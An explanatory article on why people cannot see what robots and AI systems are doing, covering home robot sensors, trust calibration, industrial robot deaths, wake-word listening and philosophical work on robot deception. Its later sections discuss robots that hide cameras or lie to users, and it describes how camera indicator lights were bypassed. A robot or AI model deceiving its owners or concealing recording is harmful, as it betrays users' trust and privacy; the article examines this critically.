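# Transparency failures in robots and AI: why users cannot see what a machine is doing or what it knows

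## What people need to know about a machine before they can trust it

Transparency, in robotics and artificial intelligence, is the degree to which a given person can find out what a system is doing, what it can do, what it knows and why it acts. It often fails in ordinary situations. People share rooms with machines without knowing whether the microphones are on. They give work to AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools) and cannot say afterwards which steps the program took. These failures matter because people decide how far to rely on a machine from what they believe about it, and they cannot see most of the facts that should inform those beliefs.

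Most of the hidden facts apply to a home robot. NEO, a humanoid from 1X, stands 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and wears a knitted suit. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists two fisheye cameras, four microphones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G connections, and a memory that retains information to personalise the robot's behaviour. 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

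Suppose 1X's robot NEO is standing still in the living room when its owner comes home from work. The owner cannot tell whether it is off or waiting with its microphones on. Its soft body does not show that 1X rates it to lift 154 pounds. The owner also cannot see what images and recordings it holds, or who has received copies. NEO may have spent the afternoon in the bedroom, and a stranger may have steered it there. Owners can schedule a remote "Expert" from 1X for chores the robot cannot yet do, and Ynet's *NEO* reported that early buyers must agree to let company employees in virtual-reality headsets look through the cameras and control the machine. If there is a broken glass in the bin, the owner cannot tell from the robot's posture why it threw the glass away.

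For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions they would ask the robot. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot had done ("Did you power off the washing machine?"). Another 12.6% were about its abilities, and 10.7% were about how well the task had gone. Why-questions, the main focus of research on explanation, made up only 9.8%, so a robot that explained only its reasons would leave most of these questions unanswered. Participants also gave why-questions the second-lowest average importance of any category. They cared most about how the robot would handle trouble and how it makes sure it is acting correctly. Novices asked for simple facts more often than experienced users did. The prompt tied participants to the task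 on the screen, and none of them had to live with the robot, so the counts are a poor guide to how much an owner would care about who receives the recordings.

### The terms, applied to one robot

A machine's internal state consists of the conditions inside it that determine its behaviour, such as its power mode, active sensors, current goal and stored data. NEO has an internal state whether or not anyone can find out what it is. Transparency concerns whether a person can find out, so it always involves both a person and a machine.

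Explainability is a system's ability to give reasons for its behaviour that a person can understand. If the owner asks about the broken glass and NEO's voice interface replies that the glass had a crack, that counts as an explanation even if it is false. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model with no access to the robot's logs may make up an answer.

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs. A researcher studying Redwood AI, the model 1X uses for chores, would try to trace how a camera image of a glass leads to a movement of the arm. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) uses the word differently, to mean a robot's ability to show its own inner workings. It also uses "legibility" for movement that clearly shows what the robot is about to do, as when it turns towards the sink before reaching for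 a plate.

A machine can easily have one of these properties without the others. A physical switch that cuts power to the microphones lets users know whether they are on, but it doesn't explain the machine's behavior. A robot can answer every question fluently and still leave its owner unaware of who watched yesterday's video. Showing users more information also doesn't by itself make a machine more transparent. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people shared control of a robot with its software. The researchers varied the feedback (visual or auditory, sparse or rich) and kept the control policy fixed. Revealing the robot's full internal belief distribution, meaning all the probabilities it was working with, brought no consistent extra benefit for coordination or trust.

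A mental model is a person's working picture of how a machine behaves and what it can do. People already have one before they meet a robot, and the textbook *Human–Robot Interaction* (Bartneck, Belpaeme et al., 2024) describes expectations of robots as high and very different from one person to the next. The picture can also become outdated. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026) points out that a robot's learned behaviour may improve while its owner still thinks of what the first session showed, or its hardware may wear out while months of uneventful use make the owner more confident.

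Oversight is the ability of a responsible person or body to observe a system, judge it and intervene. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that owners of the NEO robot schedule its tasks through an app and can stop them at any time, so they can intervene. But an owner at the office who does not know what the robot is doing has no basis for deciding when to stop it.

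### What trust should rest on

The most influential account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review published in *Human Factors* in 2004. They observe that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, as when someone leaves a robot at home and goes to work. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. A person's beliefs shape their trust, and trust shapes their intention to rely on the machine, but workload, lack of time or confidence in their own skill can keep them from acting on that intention.

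The distinction between attitude and behaviour matters because the two can differ. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people complied with irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the faults had made them more cautious. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish both attitude and behaviour from trustworthiness, which they treat as a property of the machine in a given setting. They argue that designers should try to make machines more trustworthy and let trust follow.

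Lee and See divide the information that can support trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and ability. For NEO, this would be a record of how many loads of laundry it has folded and how many shirts it has torn. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. An owner who learned that the robot recognises glassware by camera alone would have a reason to leave the kitchen light on. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether people are using it as intended.

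It is easy to understand only part of a machine's purpose. An owner who knows only that NEO does housework has misjudged what it is for, because its maker, 1X, also wants training data from the homes it works in. Ynet quoted the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, on the reason: "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product."

People also watch a machine perform and infer how it works, or learn how it works and infer what its designers wanted. Lee and See think good design should support such inferences, but hidden facts can make them wrong. If a remote employee controls NEO while it folds shirts perfectly, an owner who doesn't know this may credit the software, though the folding shows nothing about what NEO can do alone.

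Much of this scheme comes from research on trust between people, including managers, colleagues and couples, and purpose is the part that applies least well to machines. Between people, purpose corresponds to goodwill. With a machine, the relevant intentions are those of its designers, so the owner has to know something about the company as well as the device. Lee and See also report, from studies of human relationships, that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, and that trust based on understanding motives survives better than trust based only on reliable performance.

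### When relying on a robot pays

Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability. Overtrust exceeds that reliability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and the mills lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

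A small calculation shows how much a wrong belief can cost. Say that relying on the robot to carry a tray of glasses gains its owner 1 unit of convenience if it succeeds and costs 9 units if it fails. With a probability of success *p*, the expected result of each use is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9 = 10*p* − 9.

The expected gain is zero at *p* = 0.9, so relying on the robot is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. An owner who believes the figure is 95% expects to gain 0.5 per use and will hand over the tray. If the true figure is 80%, the owner will lose an average of 1.0 per use. The owner reasoned correctly, but from a believed success rate that was 15 percentage points too high.

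Trusting a robot too little also causes losses. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time but its owner believes the rate is 85%, the owner expects to lose 0.5 per use, so he carries the tray by hand and misses an expected gain of 0.5. This mistake tends to last because, as Pagliarani and colleagues note, people with low expectations of a robot don't use it and so never discover what it can do. An owner who trusts a robot too much will see failures such as broken glasses, although with a physical machine those failures can also include injuries.

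A single success rate for the whole robot may not be enough. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and "specificity" for how well it tracks a particular function or moment. Suppose the robot succeeds at fetching towels 97% of the time and at carrying glasses 80% of the time, and for both jobs a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 9. On average, fetching towels gains 0.7 points per use and carrying glasses loses 1.0. An owner who knows only the average success rate, 88.5%, will stop using the robot for both jobs and lose the benefit of the towels, while one who has seen it fetch only towels will also let it carry glasses.

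Transparency can change the stakes of relying on a machine as well as what people believe about it. If the owner can see that the robot's grip is slipping, and can stop it in time to reduce the loss per failure from 9 to 3, the robot is worth using when it succeeds more than 75% of the time. The same robot, with its 80% success rate, then yields an average gain of 0.2 per use, even though the robot itself has not improved.

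Trust can also be calibrated by luck. Suppose someone guesses that a robot is 80% reliable because it has a friendly face, and the guess happens to be right. Their trust is calibrated but not informed, because informed trust is a willingness to rely on a machine based on true beliefs about it. If a software update makes the robot worse, they will still estimate 80%.

### Four sources of opacity

An owner may lack the facts for four quite different reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

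Technical complexity is the most familiar cause of transparency failures. NEO uses a vision-language model for chores and a large language model for conversation. When its arm moved towards the glass, the movement resulted from a very large number of values set during training, not from a rule someone wrote. Giving the owner every file would not explain why the arm moved, and the engineers may not be able to explain it either.

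Poor design hides simple facts. A machine's software tracks the battery level and whether the microphones are on, but there may be no light or sound to show this, or one light may have several meanings. Movement can also be ambiguous. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that a robot arm that hesitates with a cup may be acting cautiously, replanning or failing. The person waiting for the cup cannot tell which.

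In commercial secrecy, a company has readable information about its machine but withholds it. A manufacturer can count how often its robots drop things and what share of chores its remote staff finish, but may withhold the figures to protect a trade secret or its sales. The owner lacks this information but may at least know it is missing. Deliberate concealment is meant to create a false belief. It includes hidden-state deception, in which a machine's design or behaviour conceals a capacity or internal state it has. A better indicator light would fix a design fault, but it wouldn't help if the maker wired the light to mislead. In that case, someone independent of the maker has to inspect the machine.

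All four look the same to someone in the room, but they do not affect everyone equally. An engineer can look up when a remote session began, in logs that most owners could not understand. Owners have the app and the contract, but visitors have neither. This is one reason IEEE 7001, a technical standard on transparency, sets separate requirements for different groups of people. NEO's ear rings light up blue when a remote operator has permission to take over, according to BGR, and 1X also uses them to signal battery level and attention. An owner who has learned these signals can read them from across the room, but a dinner guest would not know what the blue light means. Ynet reported that 1X promises to blur the faces of people who do not wish to appear on video, but the guest would first have to know that someone might be watching.

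## Why a motionless or silent machine may still be on

A robot that is standing still, like NEO in its owner's living room, may be in any of at least five internal states, which differ in what could make it move next. Home robots are too new to have much of an accident record, so most evidence about people mistaking one state for another comes from factories, where US agencies investigate deaths and publish their findings.

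| State | What is live | What could cause movement |
|---|---|---|
| Unpowered | Nothing draws on the supply, but parts may hold stored energy | Gravity, a spring or trapped pressure |
| Standby | The controller, usually the network connection and often the microphones | A command, a schedule or a spoken wake word |
| Waiting for a signal | The whole machine, with its program running | A sensor reading |
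| Protective stop | The controller and, in some designs, the motors | A reset |
| Stalled | The drives, which are pushing against an obstacle | The obstacle giving way |

A protective stop is an automatic halt that a safety device triggers, for instance when someone opens a gate or steps through a light beam. It does not always cut the power. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories, which look the same to someone standing beside the machine. In category 0 the motors lose power at once, in category 1 the machine brakes and then loses power, and in category 2 it halts with the motors still energised.

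Even an unpowered machine can move. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, warns of energy left in capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders. A raised part can also fall. ISHN's *Company cited previously for hazard that killed worker* (2012) describes a conveyor in Dayton, Ohio, that lowered during a "power down" and pinned and killed a worker.

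A robot waiting for a signal is probably the easiest to misread. It may stand still for minutes because no part has arrived, and a worker cleaning its sensors can accidentally trigger the signal. Michigan State University's *Case 135* reports the death of a 46-year-old foreman in the cell of a robot that lifted parts out of a press. He entered past the control panel, where there was no barrier, to clean the sensors that signal when a part is ready. When he handled a sensor connector, the arm came forward, struck him in the back and pinned him inside the open press. The cell's gate had a key system that should have enforced manual mode, but the system was faulty, and even manual mode left the electrical power connected.

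Turning off one part of a system can leave another part live. *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform*, from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describes a 23-year-old at a Nebraska meat-packing plant who apparently stepped onto a conveyor to watch a mechanic work on it. The conveyor was off, but the light sensors and a robotic platform overhead still had power. When his foot tripped a sensor, the platform came down on his head.

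### The stalled robot of July 1984

On July 21, 1984, a 34-year-old man was working with a hydraulic Unimate robot at a die-casting plant. In a 27-step cycle of about a minute, the robot took castings from a machine, dipped them in a tank and placed them in a trimming press. The man had 15 years' experience in die casting and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, based on a site visit a month later, concludes that he either climbed the safety rail or walked through a gap beside it. He was carrying an air gun, and coworkers thought he meant to clean scrap metal off the floor. The gate had an interlock that stops the robot when the gate opens, but he did not use the gate, so the robot kept running.

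The back end of the robot pinned a worker against a steel safety pole. The robot stalled against his body and, though no longer moving, "continued to apply pressure on the chest area," according to the accident report. The man at the next station could not see the accident and came to look only after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Coworkers then struggled to move the robot with its teach pendant, the hand-held controller used to program it. *Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) reports that the director of manufacturing freed the worker about 30 minutes after the robot trapped him, using a second pendant taken from another robot. The worker died five days later. There was no autopsy, but he had no outward signs of crushing and his X-rays were negative, which fits sustained pressure better than a violent blow.

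The robot was running when the worker went in, so he had not mistaken a still robot for one that was off. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (December 1984), a warning to employers, suggests he presumed that the space behind the robot was safe because the arm did not work there. After the robot stalled, it was motionless but still exerting force that rescuers could not release.

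Etherton and Collins also describe a death in October 1986. A robot arm making a normal programmed move knocked a 51-year-old operator onto a conveyor and pressed down on his chest. His colleagues found him near death. He died of asphyxia from compression, with eight broken ribs. His employer later put a time limit on each of the robot's movements. If the arm stalls or takes longer than the limit, the system cuts drive power without anyone having to notice the problem.

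### Lockout and the reset button

With lockout, a worker doesn't have to guess the machine's state. Under OSHA's rule, the worker shuts the machine down, disconnects it from every energy source and puts a personal lock on each switch or valve so nobody can restore the supply. The worker then releases or blocks any stored energy, for example by bleeding off pressure or propping up a raised arm, and checks that the machine has no power, usually by trying to start it. Normally only the person who fitted a lock may remove it.

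A person inside a robot's enclosure may have no control over when the robot restarts after a protective stop. On December 2, 2024, an 18-year-old maintenance worker entered a robot's enclosure to clean a sensor, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a notice on a safety-engineering website. The entrance sensors stopped the robot as he came in. A coworker who did not know he was there reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. These details come only from SAFTENG's notice. As of May 2025, OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" did not list the death, and the newest entry was from February 2024.

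The entrance sensors had stopped the robot when the worker walked in. He understood why it was still, but his coworker thought it needed restarting. The American robot safety standard of 1986, quoted by Etherton and Collins, requires someone to close the gate and deliberately operate the restart controls before a robot returns to automatic operation. According to SAFTENG, the coworker did both. A manual reposted on ManualsHive is stricter, requiring the reset button to be somewhere with a complete view of the hazardous area. That would help only if the coworker looked, whereas a lock on the power supply would have prevented the restart either way.

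Food Engineering reported a death similar to the 2024 one. At a bottling plant in Jacksonville, someone restarted a palletizing machine while a colleague was clearing glass from beneath its hoist.

Lockout takes time, and workers skip it for small jobs. In June 2016 a sensor fault stopped a machine in a robot cell at Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Alabama. *Decision and Order*, from OSHRC, the commission that reviews contested OSHA citations, records that several employees, including two supervisors, went in without lockout to find the problem, although both OSHA's standards and the company's own rules required it. A robot started and crushed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old operator who had worked there for about three months. She died the next day. The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023) reports that Ajin pleaded guilty in a criminal case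 in 2020 and had to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) reports a further $1.3 million in penalties.

Two supervisors were in the cell, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation. A sensor fault gives people reason to think the machine can't run, but clearing the fault may remove the only thing keeping it still. The Michigan foreman and the 18-year-old were also attending to sensors.

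### How a device listens before it "starts" recording

Silence can mislead people in much the same way as stillness. A voice assistant that makes no sound and shows no light must already be processing sound, or it could not respond to its wake word, the phrase that activates it. Apple's Siri team described one such system in *Hey Siri* (2017), and its main steps are these:

1. The microphone turns sound into a stream of 16,000 numbers a second.
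2. A small, low-power processor divides the stream into frames of about a hundredth of a second. It feeds around 20 frames at a time, or 0.2 seconds of sound, to a small neural network.
3. The network estimates which speech sounds are present. Software combines these estimates over time into a score for how closely the sound matches the phrase.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the main processor wakes and checks the same audio with a larger network.
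5. If the larger network also finds a match, the device activates and sends audio to the company's servers. The servers check the phrase again and can cancel the request.

A device that responds to a wake word keeps its microphone on while it waits for the word. Its maker can still truthfully say that it records only after the wake word, because what most people call recording starts later than the microphone does. A mute switch that cuts the microphone's power stops it from picking up sound. A software mute may leave the microphone on and block the audio at a later stage, and the owner can't tell from outside which kind of mute the device has.

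If designers set the threshold high, the device fails to respond to some people who are speaking to it, and if they set it low, it activates when nobody is. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured false activations by playing 134 hours of television shows, twice, near popular smart speakers in the United States and Britain. They found up to 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. On some devices, a tenth of the false activations lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture a sentence or two of private conversation. At 0.95 an hour, a speaker beside a television that is on for four hours a day would activate by mistake almost four times a day.

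*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), by Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, reports hundreds of accidental triggers across 11 smart speakers. The word "unacceptable", for example, could activate Amazon's Alexa. These errors happen because the detector responds to sounds and not to meaning. The tests used television dialogue, which differs from household talk, so the high count may not reflect what happens in homes. Manufacturers have also had six years since then to change their detectors.

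### What a dark light is worth

A state indicator is a light, sound, gesture or display that tells people what mode a machine or sensor is in. Lights are the most common kind. Fraunhofer IAO's *Operation Mode Off*, a design guide, recommends turning off a robot's status light to show that the robot is off. This is familiar and easy to understand, but an unlit light could also be broken, and people can't tell the difference by looking at it.

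How reliably a dark light shows that a camera is off depends on the wiring. In the safest arrangement, the light and the camera share a power line, so the camera cannot get current unless the light does too. If software turns them on with separate commands, the camera can run with the light off because of a bug or because someone changed the program.

A camera's indicator light can stay dark during filming even if it is wired to the image sensor. *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) examined the webcams in MacBooks and iMacs that Apple had sold until about 2008. The light was connected to the sensor's standby signal rather than its power supply, and it went out when the signal put the sensor on standby. The two researchers found that they could configure the sensor to ignore this signal. By reprogramming the chip inside the camera, which did not require an administrator's password, they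 got it to film with the light off. An indicator light is reliable only if it is connected to something the camera can't work without, such as its power supply.

Good wiring does not stop an owner with tools from disabling a recording light. 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta's Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* (2025) describes a hobbyist who charged customers to disable the light on Meta's camera glasses. Meta had designed the glasses not to record when something covered the light, but the modification got around this. The wearer knows when the glasses are filming, but the people in front of the lens rely on the light, and they are the targets if the wearer wants to film in secret.

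A hypothetical example puts numbers on the difference. Suppose a camera is on 10% of the time, its light shows in 98% of those cases, and the light never comes on by mistake. Out of 1,000 moments, the camera is on in 100 and off in 900. The light is dark in 2 of the 100 and in all of the 900. The chance that the camera is on when the light is dark is therefore

2 / (2 + 900) ≈ 0.2%.

Now suppose software suppresses the light in half of the cases when the camera is on. The light is then dark in 50 of the 100, and the chance becomes

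50 / (50 + 900) ≈ 5.3%.

Someone who never looked at the light would put the chance that the camera is on at 10%. Seeing the light off lowers that chance to about 0.2% if the light is reliable, but only to about 5% if the light is sometimes suppressed. The owner would struggle to tell which kind of light a camera has, because both kinds come on regularly and would pass a casual test.

A mobile robot needs its cameras to get around, so they are likely to be on for much more than a tenth of the day. If they are on half the time, the chance that the robot is filming when its light is off is 2% with the reliable light and 33% with the suppressed one. These figures are averages over all moments, but anyone who deliberately suppresses a light will do it when they most want to watch, so the chance in a bedroom could be far higher.

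### Blocking a sensor

If a cover blocks a camera's lens, people don't have to rely on the camera's indicator light. Similarly, if a robot's power supply is locked off, they don't have to judge whether it is safe by whether it looks stopped. *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies on how home robots might show or guarantee that a sensor is off.

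In an online survey, 90 people read descriptions of 12 home assistants, which combined four levels of movement, from fixed in one spot to free on every floor, with three levels of interaction, from only watching to handling objects. Privacy concern rose with both movement and interaction, but movement had the larger effect. Participants explained that they could put a stationary device in a room where nothing private happened, a precaution that doesn't work with a roaming robot. One wrote of a robot that could change floors, "there is no safe place in the house." Besides movement and handling, participants most often mentioned the internet connection, the camera and the microphone.

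Windl and colleagues then asked 22 people, in three focus groups, to invent ways for a robot to show that these three were off. Of the 86 ideas they produced, 53 only signal that a function is off, for example with a light, a spoken message or crossed arms. The other 33 are meant to physically prevent the function, and include camera shutters, a soundproof box that blocks Wi-Fi, and a robot that removes its own head. Several participants pointed out that a signal requires trust in the manufacturer. One preferred prevention for that reason: "Even if we can't really trust the company – it's a physical barrier."

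Finally, 1,720 people each read a one-sentence description of one of the 86 ideas and rated it on eight 100-point scales, giving each idea about 20 ratings. Eight of the ten best-rated ideas were physical preventions. A robot covering its camera had the highest average privacy rating, 80.5, compared with 43.6 for a light signalling that the camera was off. That 37-point gap is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few raters. Removing the microphone's cable scored 76.0, and detaching the microphone scored 74.8.

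Blocking did not always score higher than other ideas. A cover over the microphone scored 50.4, slightly below the 54.4 for a light showing that the microphone was off, possibly because people realise that a covered microphone can still pick up speech. Facing the wall to stop the microphone recording scored 14.4, and parking against a pillow scored 15.0. Most of the ideas did about equally well overall, and a statistical grouping put 80 of the 86 in a single cluster.

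The wording of the descriptions may have mattered too. Each one said that the robot acted either "to physically prevent" a function or "to signal" that the function was off. Several actions appeared in both forms, and for most of them the two average privacy scores differed by six points or less. Covering the ears scored higher as a signal (39.0) than as a way to block the microphone (21.9). The widest gap was for a robot that disabled its rotation, which scored 66.6 when the purpose was to prevent the camera from recording and 23.8 when it was to signal that the camera was off. Yet a robot that cannot turn can still film whatever is in front of it. Another of the ten best-rated ideas, a robot that blocks its own movement to prevent filming, also leaves the lens uncovered.

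Participants rated written descriptions of the actions without seeing a robot perform them, so the ratings measure how protective an action sounds, and a person could feel safe for a bad reason. Crossing its arms to show that the internet was disconnected scored 72.7 for privacy, though a robot could cross its arms while online. Windl and colleagues did not consider whether engineers could build robots that perform these actions, and they recommend tests with prototypes. The case for shutters and switches is stronger than these scores alone would make it, because it rests mainly on the fact that a closed shutter blocks the lens.

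Blocking a robot's sensors can stop it from working, whereas an indicator light does not. A robot with a covered camera may be unable to fold laundry or find its way to the kitchen, and focus group participants noted that many of the physical measures make no sense while the robot is in the middle of a task. Windl and colleagues accept that a signal is sometimes the better choice for this reason. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, recommend both visible indicators of what a system is sensing and controls to mute it. Muting could have serious consequences in a care setting, because a muted microphone will not pick up a call for help after a fall.

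Participants also observed that disabling the robot's camera, microphone and internet connection leaves almost no way to restart it. A button on its body would work for an owner in the same room, but not for one at the office. Some participants wanted restarting to be inconvenient. A robot that can unplug its own microphone can also plug it back in, so they suggested hiding the removed parts or shutting the robot in a box that locks from the outside. The owner would know that a locked-up robot was not listening in the living room, but would have to unlock the box before the robot could do any chores.

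## Why appearance and claims mislead about what a machine can do

Covering a robot's camera protects only people who know where its cameras are and what they can see, and many people guess this from the robot's shape. In an interview study by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Windl and colleagues, participants assumed that a humanoid's camera worked like human eyes and could not see behind the robot. They did not mind the robot recording its interactions with them as long as they knew about it. They worried more about what it might record by accident while moving around or interacting with someone else, and they wanted it to notify them when this happened. But anyone who thinks a robot sees only what it faces will underestimate how often it records things by accident, and may feel safe typing a password behind it.

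Inferring abilities from appearance works well for people because human abilities come in a fixed combination. People's eyes see what is in front of them, and someone who turns away has stopped watching. Engineers choose each part of a robot separately, so they can put a lens in the back of the head, a microphone in the foot, or eyes on the face with nothing behind them. A head suggests a single field of view, but it doesn't limit how many cameras the robot has or how wide an angle they cover.

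People guess what a machine can do largely without thinking. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) describes anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to things that are not human, as an automatic process. It lists three causes from earlier psychology: people know more about humans than about machines, they want to predict what is around them, and they want company. Movement alone can trigger anthropomorphism, and some owners name their robot vacuum cleaners. As a result, people may believe that a humanoid robot has feelings when it doesn't, and also fail to realize that it can see behind itself.

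### Dishonest anthropomorphism

A designer can exploit these guesses deliberately. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) includes "honest anthropomorphism" among its five principles for protecting privacy around home robots. It gives the hypothetical example of a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. People have learned from each other that averted eyes mean they aren't being watched, so the person might start undressing.

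In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Leong and Selinger (2019) called violations of this principle "dishonest anthropomorphism" and classified them and the resulting harms. They wanted robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people. A robot can also hide abilities other than a camera. Grossman's *Block that metaphor* (2018), a report from a conference where privacy scholars discussed a draft of the paper, mentions robots that could detect tiny facial reactions. People cannot control these reactions and usually assume that nobody notices them.

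One suggestion at the conference was to focus on abuse instead of dishonesty, since existing laws already prohibit unfair and deceptive practices. Regulators would then not have to decide which humanlike features amount to a lie. This approach would be harder to apply to a robot whose friendly face misleads people without causing obvious harm.

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Dishonest anthropomorphism includes both pretending to have an ability and hiding one. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), argues that critics have wrongly treated these as the same problem. On his definition, a robot deceives when it gives a signal, through speech, behaviour or appearance, that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal. The violation must also serve some further purpose, which may belong to the robot or to someone behind it. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by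 what the signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot might give a patient a false picture of their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or internal state that the robot lacks. A robot might turn its eyes towards a person although it cannot see.
- Hidden state deception conceals one that the robot does have, as when it looks away while its camera records.

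Danaher's definition of deception requires a further purpose, so it leaves out many of the mistakes people make about robots. If engineers gave a humanoid a wide-angle lens to keep it from bumping into furniture, someone who thinks it cannot see behind itself would be wrong but not deceived under this definition. That person needs the correct information as much as someone who was deceived.

Danaher thinks that what people call superficial state deception is usually not deception. He is answering critics such as the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who objects to robots that laugh, cry or express concern because they lead people to believe in a mutual relationship that does not exist. His answer depends on what he calls ethical behaviourism, the view that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another being feels or can do. His own partner cannot inspect his feelings and has to judge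 them by how he acts. If a robot gave equally good evidence, Danaher argues, its lack of living tissue or a brain would not be a sufficient reason to dismiss that evidence.

He accepts that a robot's appearance can still give a false impression, and he proposes checking whether its behaviour is complete and consistent. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, but a person could test its sight by asking it to describe their clothes or by watching whether its gaze follows them around the room. A robot that is sometimes affectionate but at other times acts against its owner's interests may be a false friend.

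### Whether behaviour can reveal a false appearance

In *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, Musiał (2023) argues that these checks cannot identify the deception they are meant to detect. He imagines a couple, A and B. B does everything their culture regards as a sign of love but does not want to marry, so A concludes that the love is not genuine. In a second version, B agrees to marry, and A believes the love is genuine even though B's behaviour has become less complete and less consistent. In a third, A leaves, and B behaves in exactly the same way towards a new partner, C, who never doubts B's sincerity.

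B treats A and C identically, so completeness and consistency cannot settle which of them is right. Each has to decide which behaviour matters and what best explains it. Someone judging a robot has the same problem. They cannot tell from a list of what the robot does how much affectionate behaviour is enough, or whether a missing piece is a minor gap or a sign of pretence.

Danaher had already answered a similar objection about how to determine a robot's moral status. In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, Smids (2020) argued that the strongest version of the theory has to infer the best explanation of a robot's behaviour, and so cannot stay neutral about what lies behind it. According to Musiał, Danaher accepted that such inferences are legitimate and that what happens inside a robot matters, but maintained that behaviour is the only evidence of it. Musiał considers this insufficient because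 Danaher still thought it adequate to compare a robot's behaviour with that of other beings.

The dispute is hardest to resolve for feelings, since nobody knows which part of a robot to examine for sadness. Sight is easier because an engineer can open the head and see whether there is a camera behind the eyes. We rarely have that kind of evidence about a friend. Inspection matters even more for hidden abilities, because a robot that films in secret can behave with perfect consistency, and watching it for longer will not expose the camera.

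### Why Danaher calls hidden-state deception betrayal

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind. He thinks that allowing it whenever it serves a greater good would be too permissive for social robots, and he draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's book *On Betrayal* to argue for a stricter rule.

Margalit distinguishes thin relations, such as those between a buyer and a seller, from thick relations, such as those between friends or relatives. A contract settles most of what people in a thin relation owe each other. A shared history and a sense of belonging hold a thick relation together, and the people in it owe each other loyalty. A person who is betrayed has good reason to rethink what the relationship meant. Betrayal usually involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair.

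Danaher argues that some robots can enter thick relations. Companies market them as companions and carers, and their owners may come to share memories and routines with them. If a companion robot secretly records its owner for the manufacturer, it puts an outsider's interests ahead of those of the person it owes loyalty to. Danaher considers this worse than covert tracking by an ordinary digital service because the robot's signs of friendship led its owner to expect loyalty. Danaher also holds that appeals to a greater good must meet a higher standard to justify such recording, since people do not lightly set aside loyalty to a friend.

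The argument covers only some machines. Danaher expects driverless cars and robot baristas to remain in thin relations with people, and a robot that only folds laundry might too. For such machines, he mentions another possible protection, the legal duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. Lawmakers would have to extend that duty well beyond the few professions it now covers.

Danaher also acknowledges an irony in his position. If a robot's friendliness is fake, there is no thick relation to betray, so he can explain the special harm only by accepting that the friendliness may be genuine. He probably underestimates the critics' argument here. A con artist who fakes a friendship to get into someone's house wrongs the victim, even though no friendship existed. A company that uses a robot the same way is open to the same complaint, whether or not the robot can be a friend.

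### How people judged three deceptive robots

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested whether the public also distinguishes between Danaher's three kinds of deception. They analysed answers from 498 people recruited online, each of whom read one of three short scenarios. The table gives average ratings and the share of participants who said the behaviour was deceptive.

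| Scenario | Kind of deception | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | External state | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| A robot in a shop says that carrying a couch will leave it sore | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

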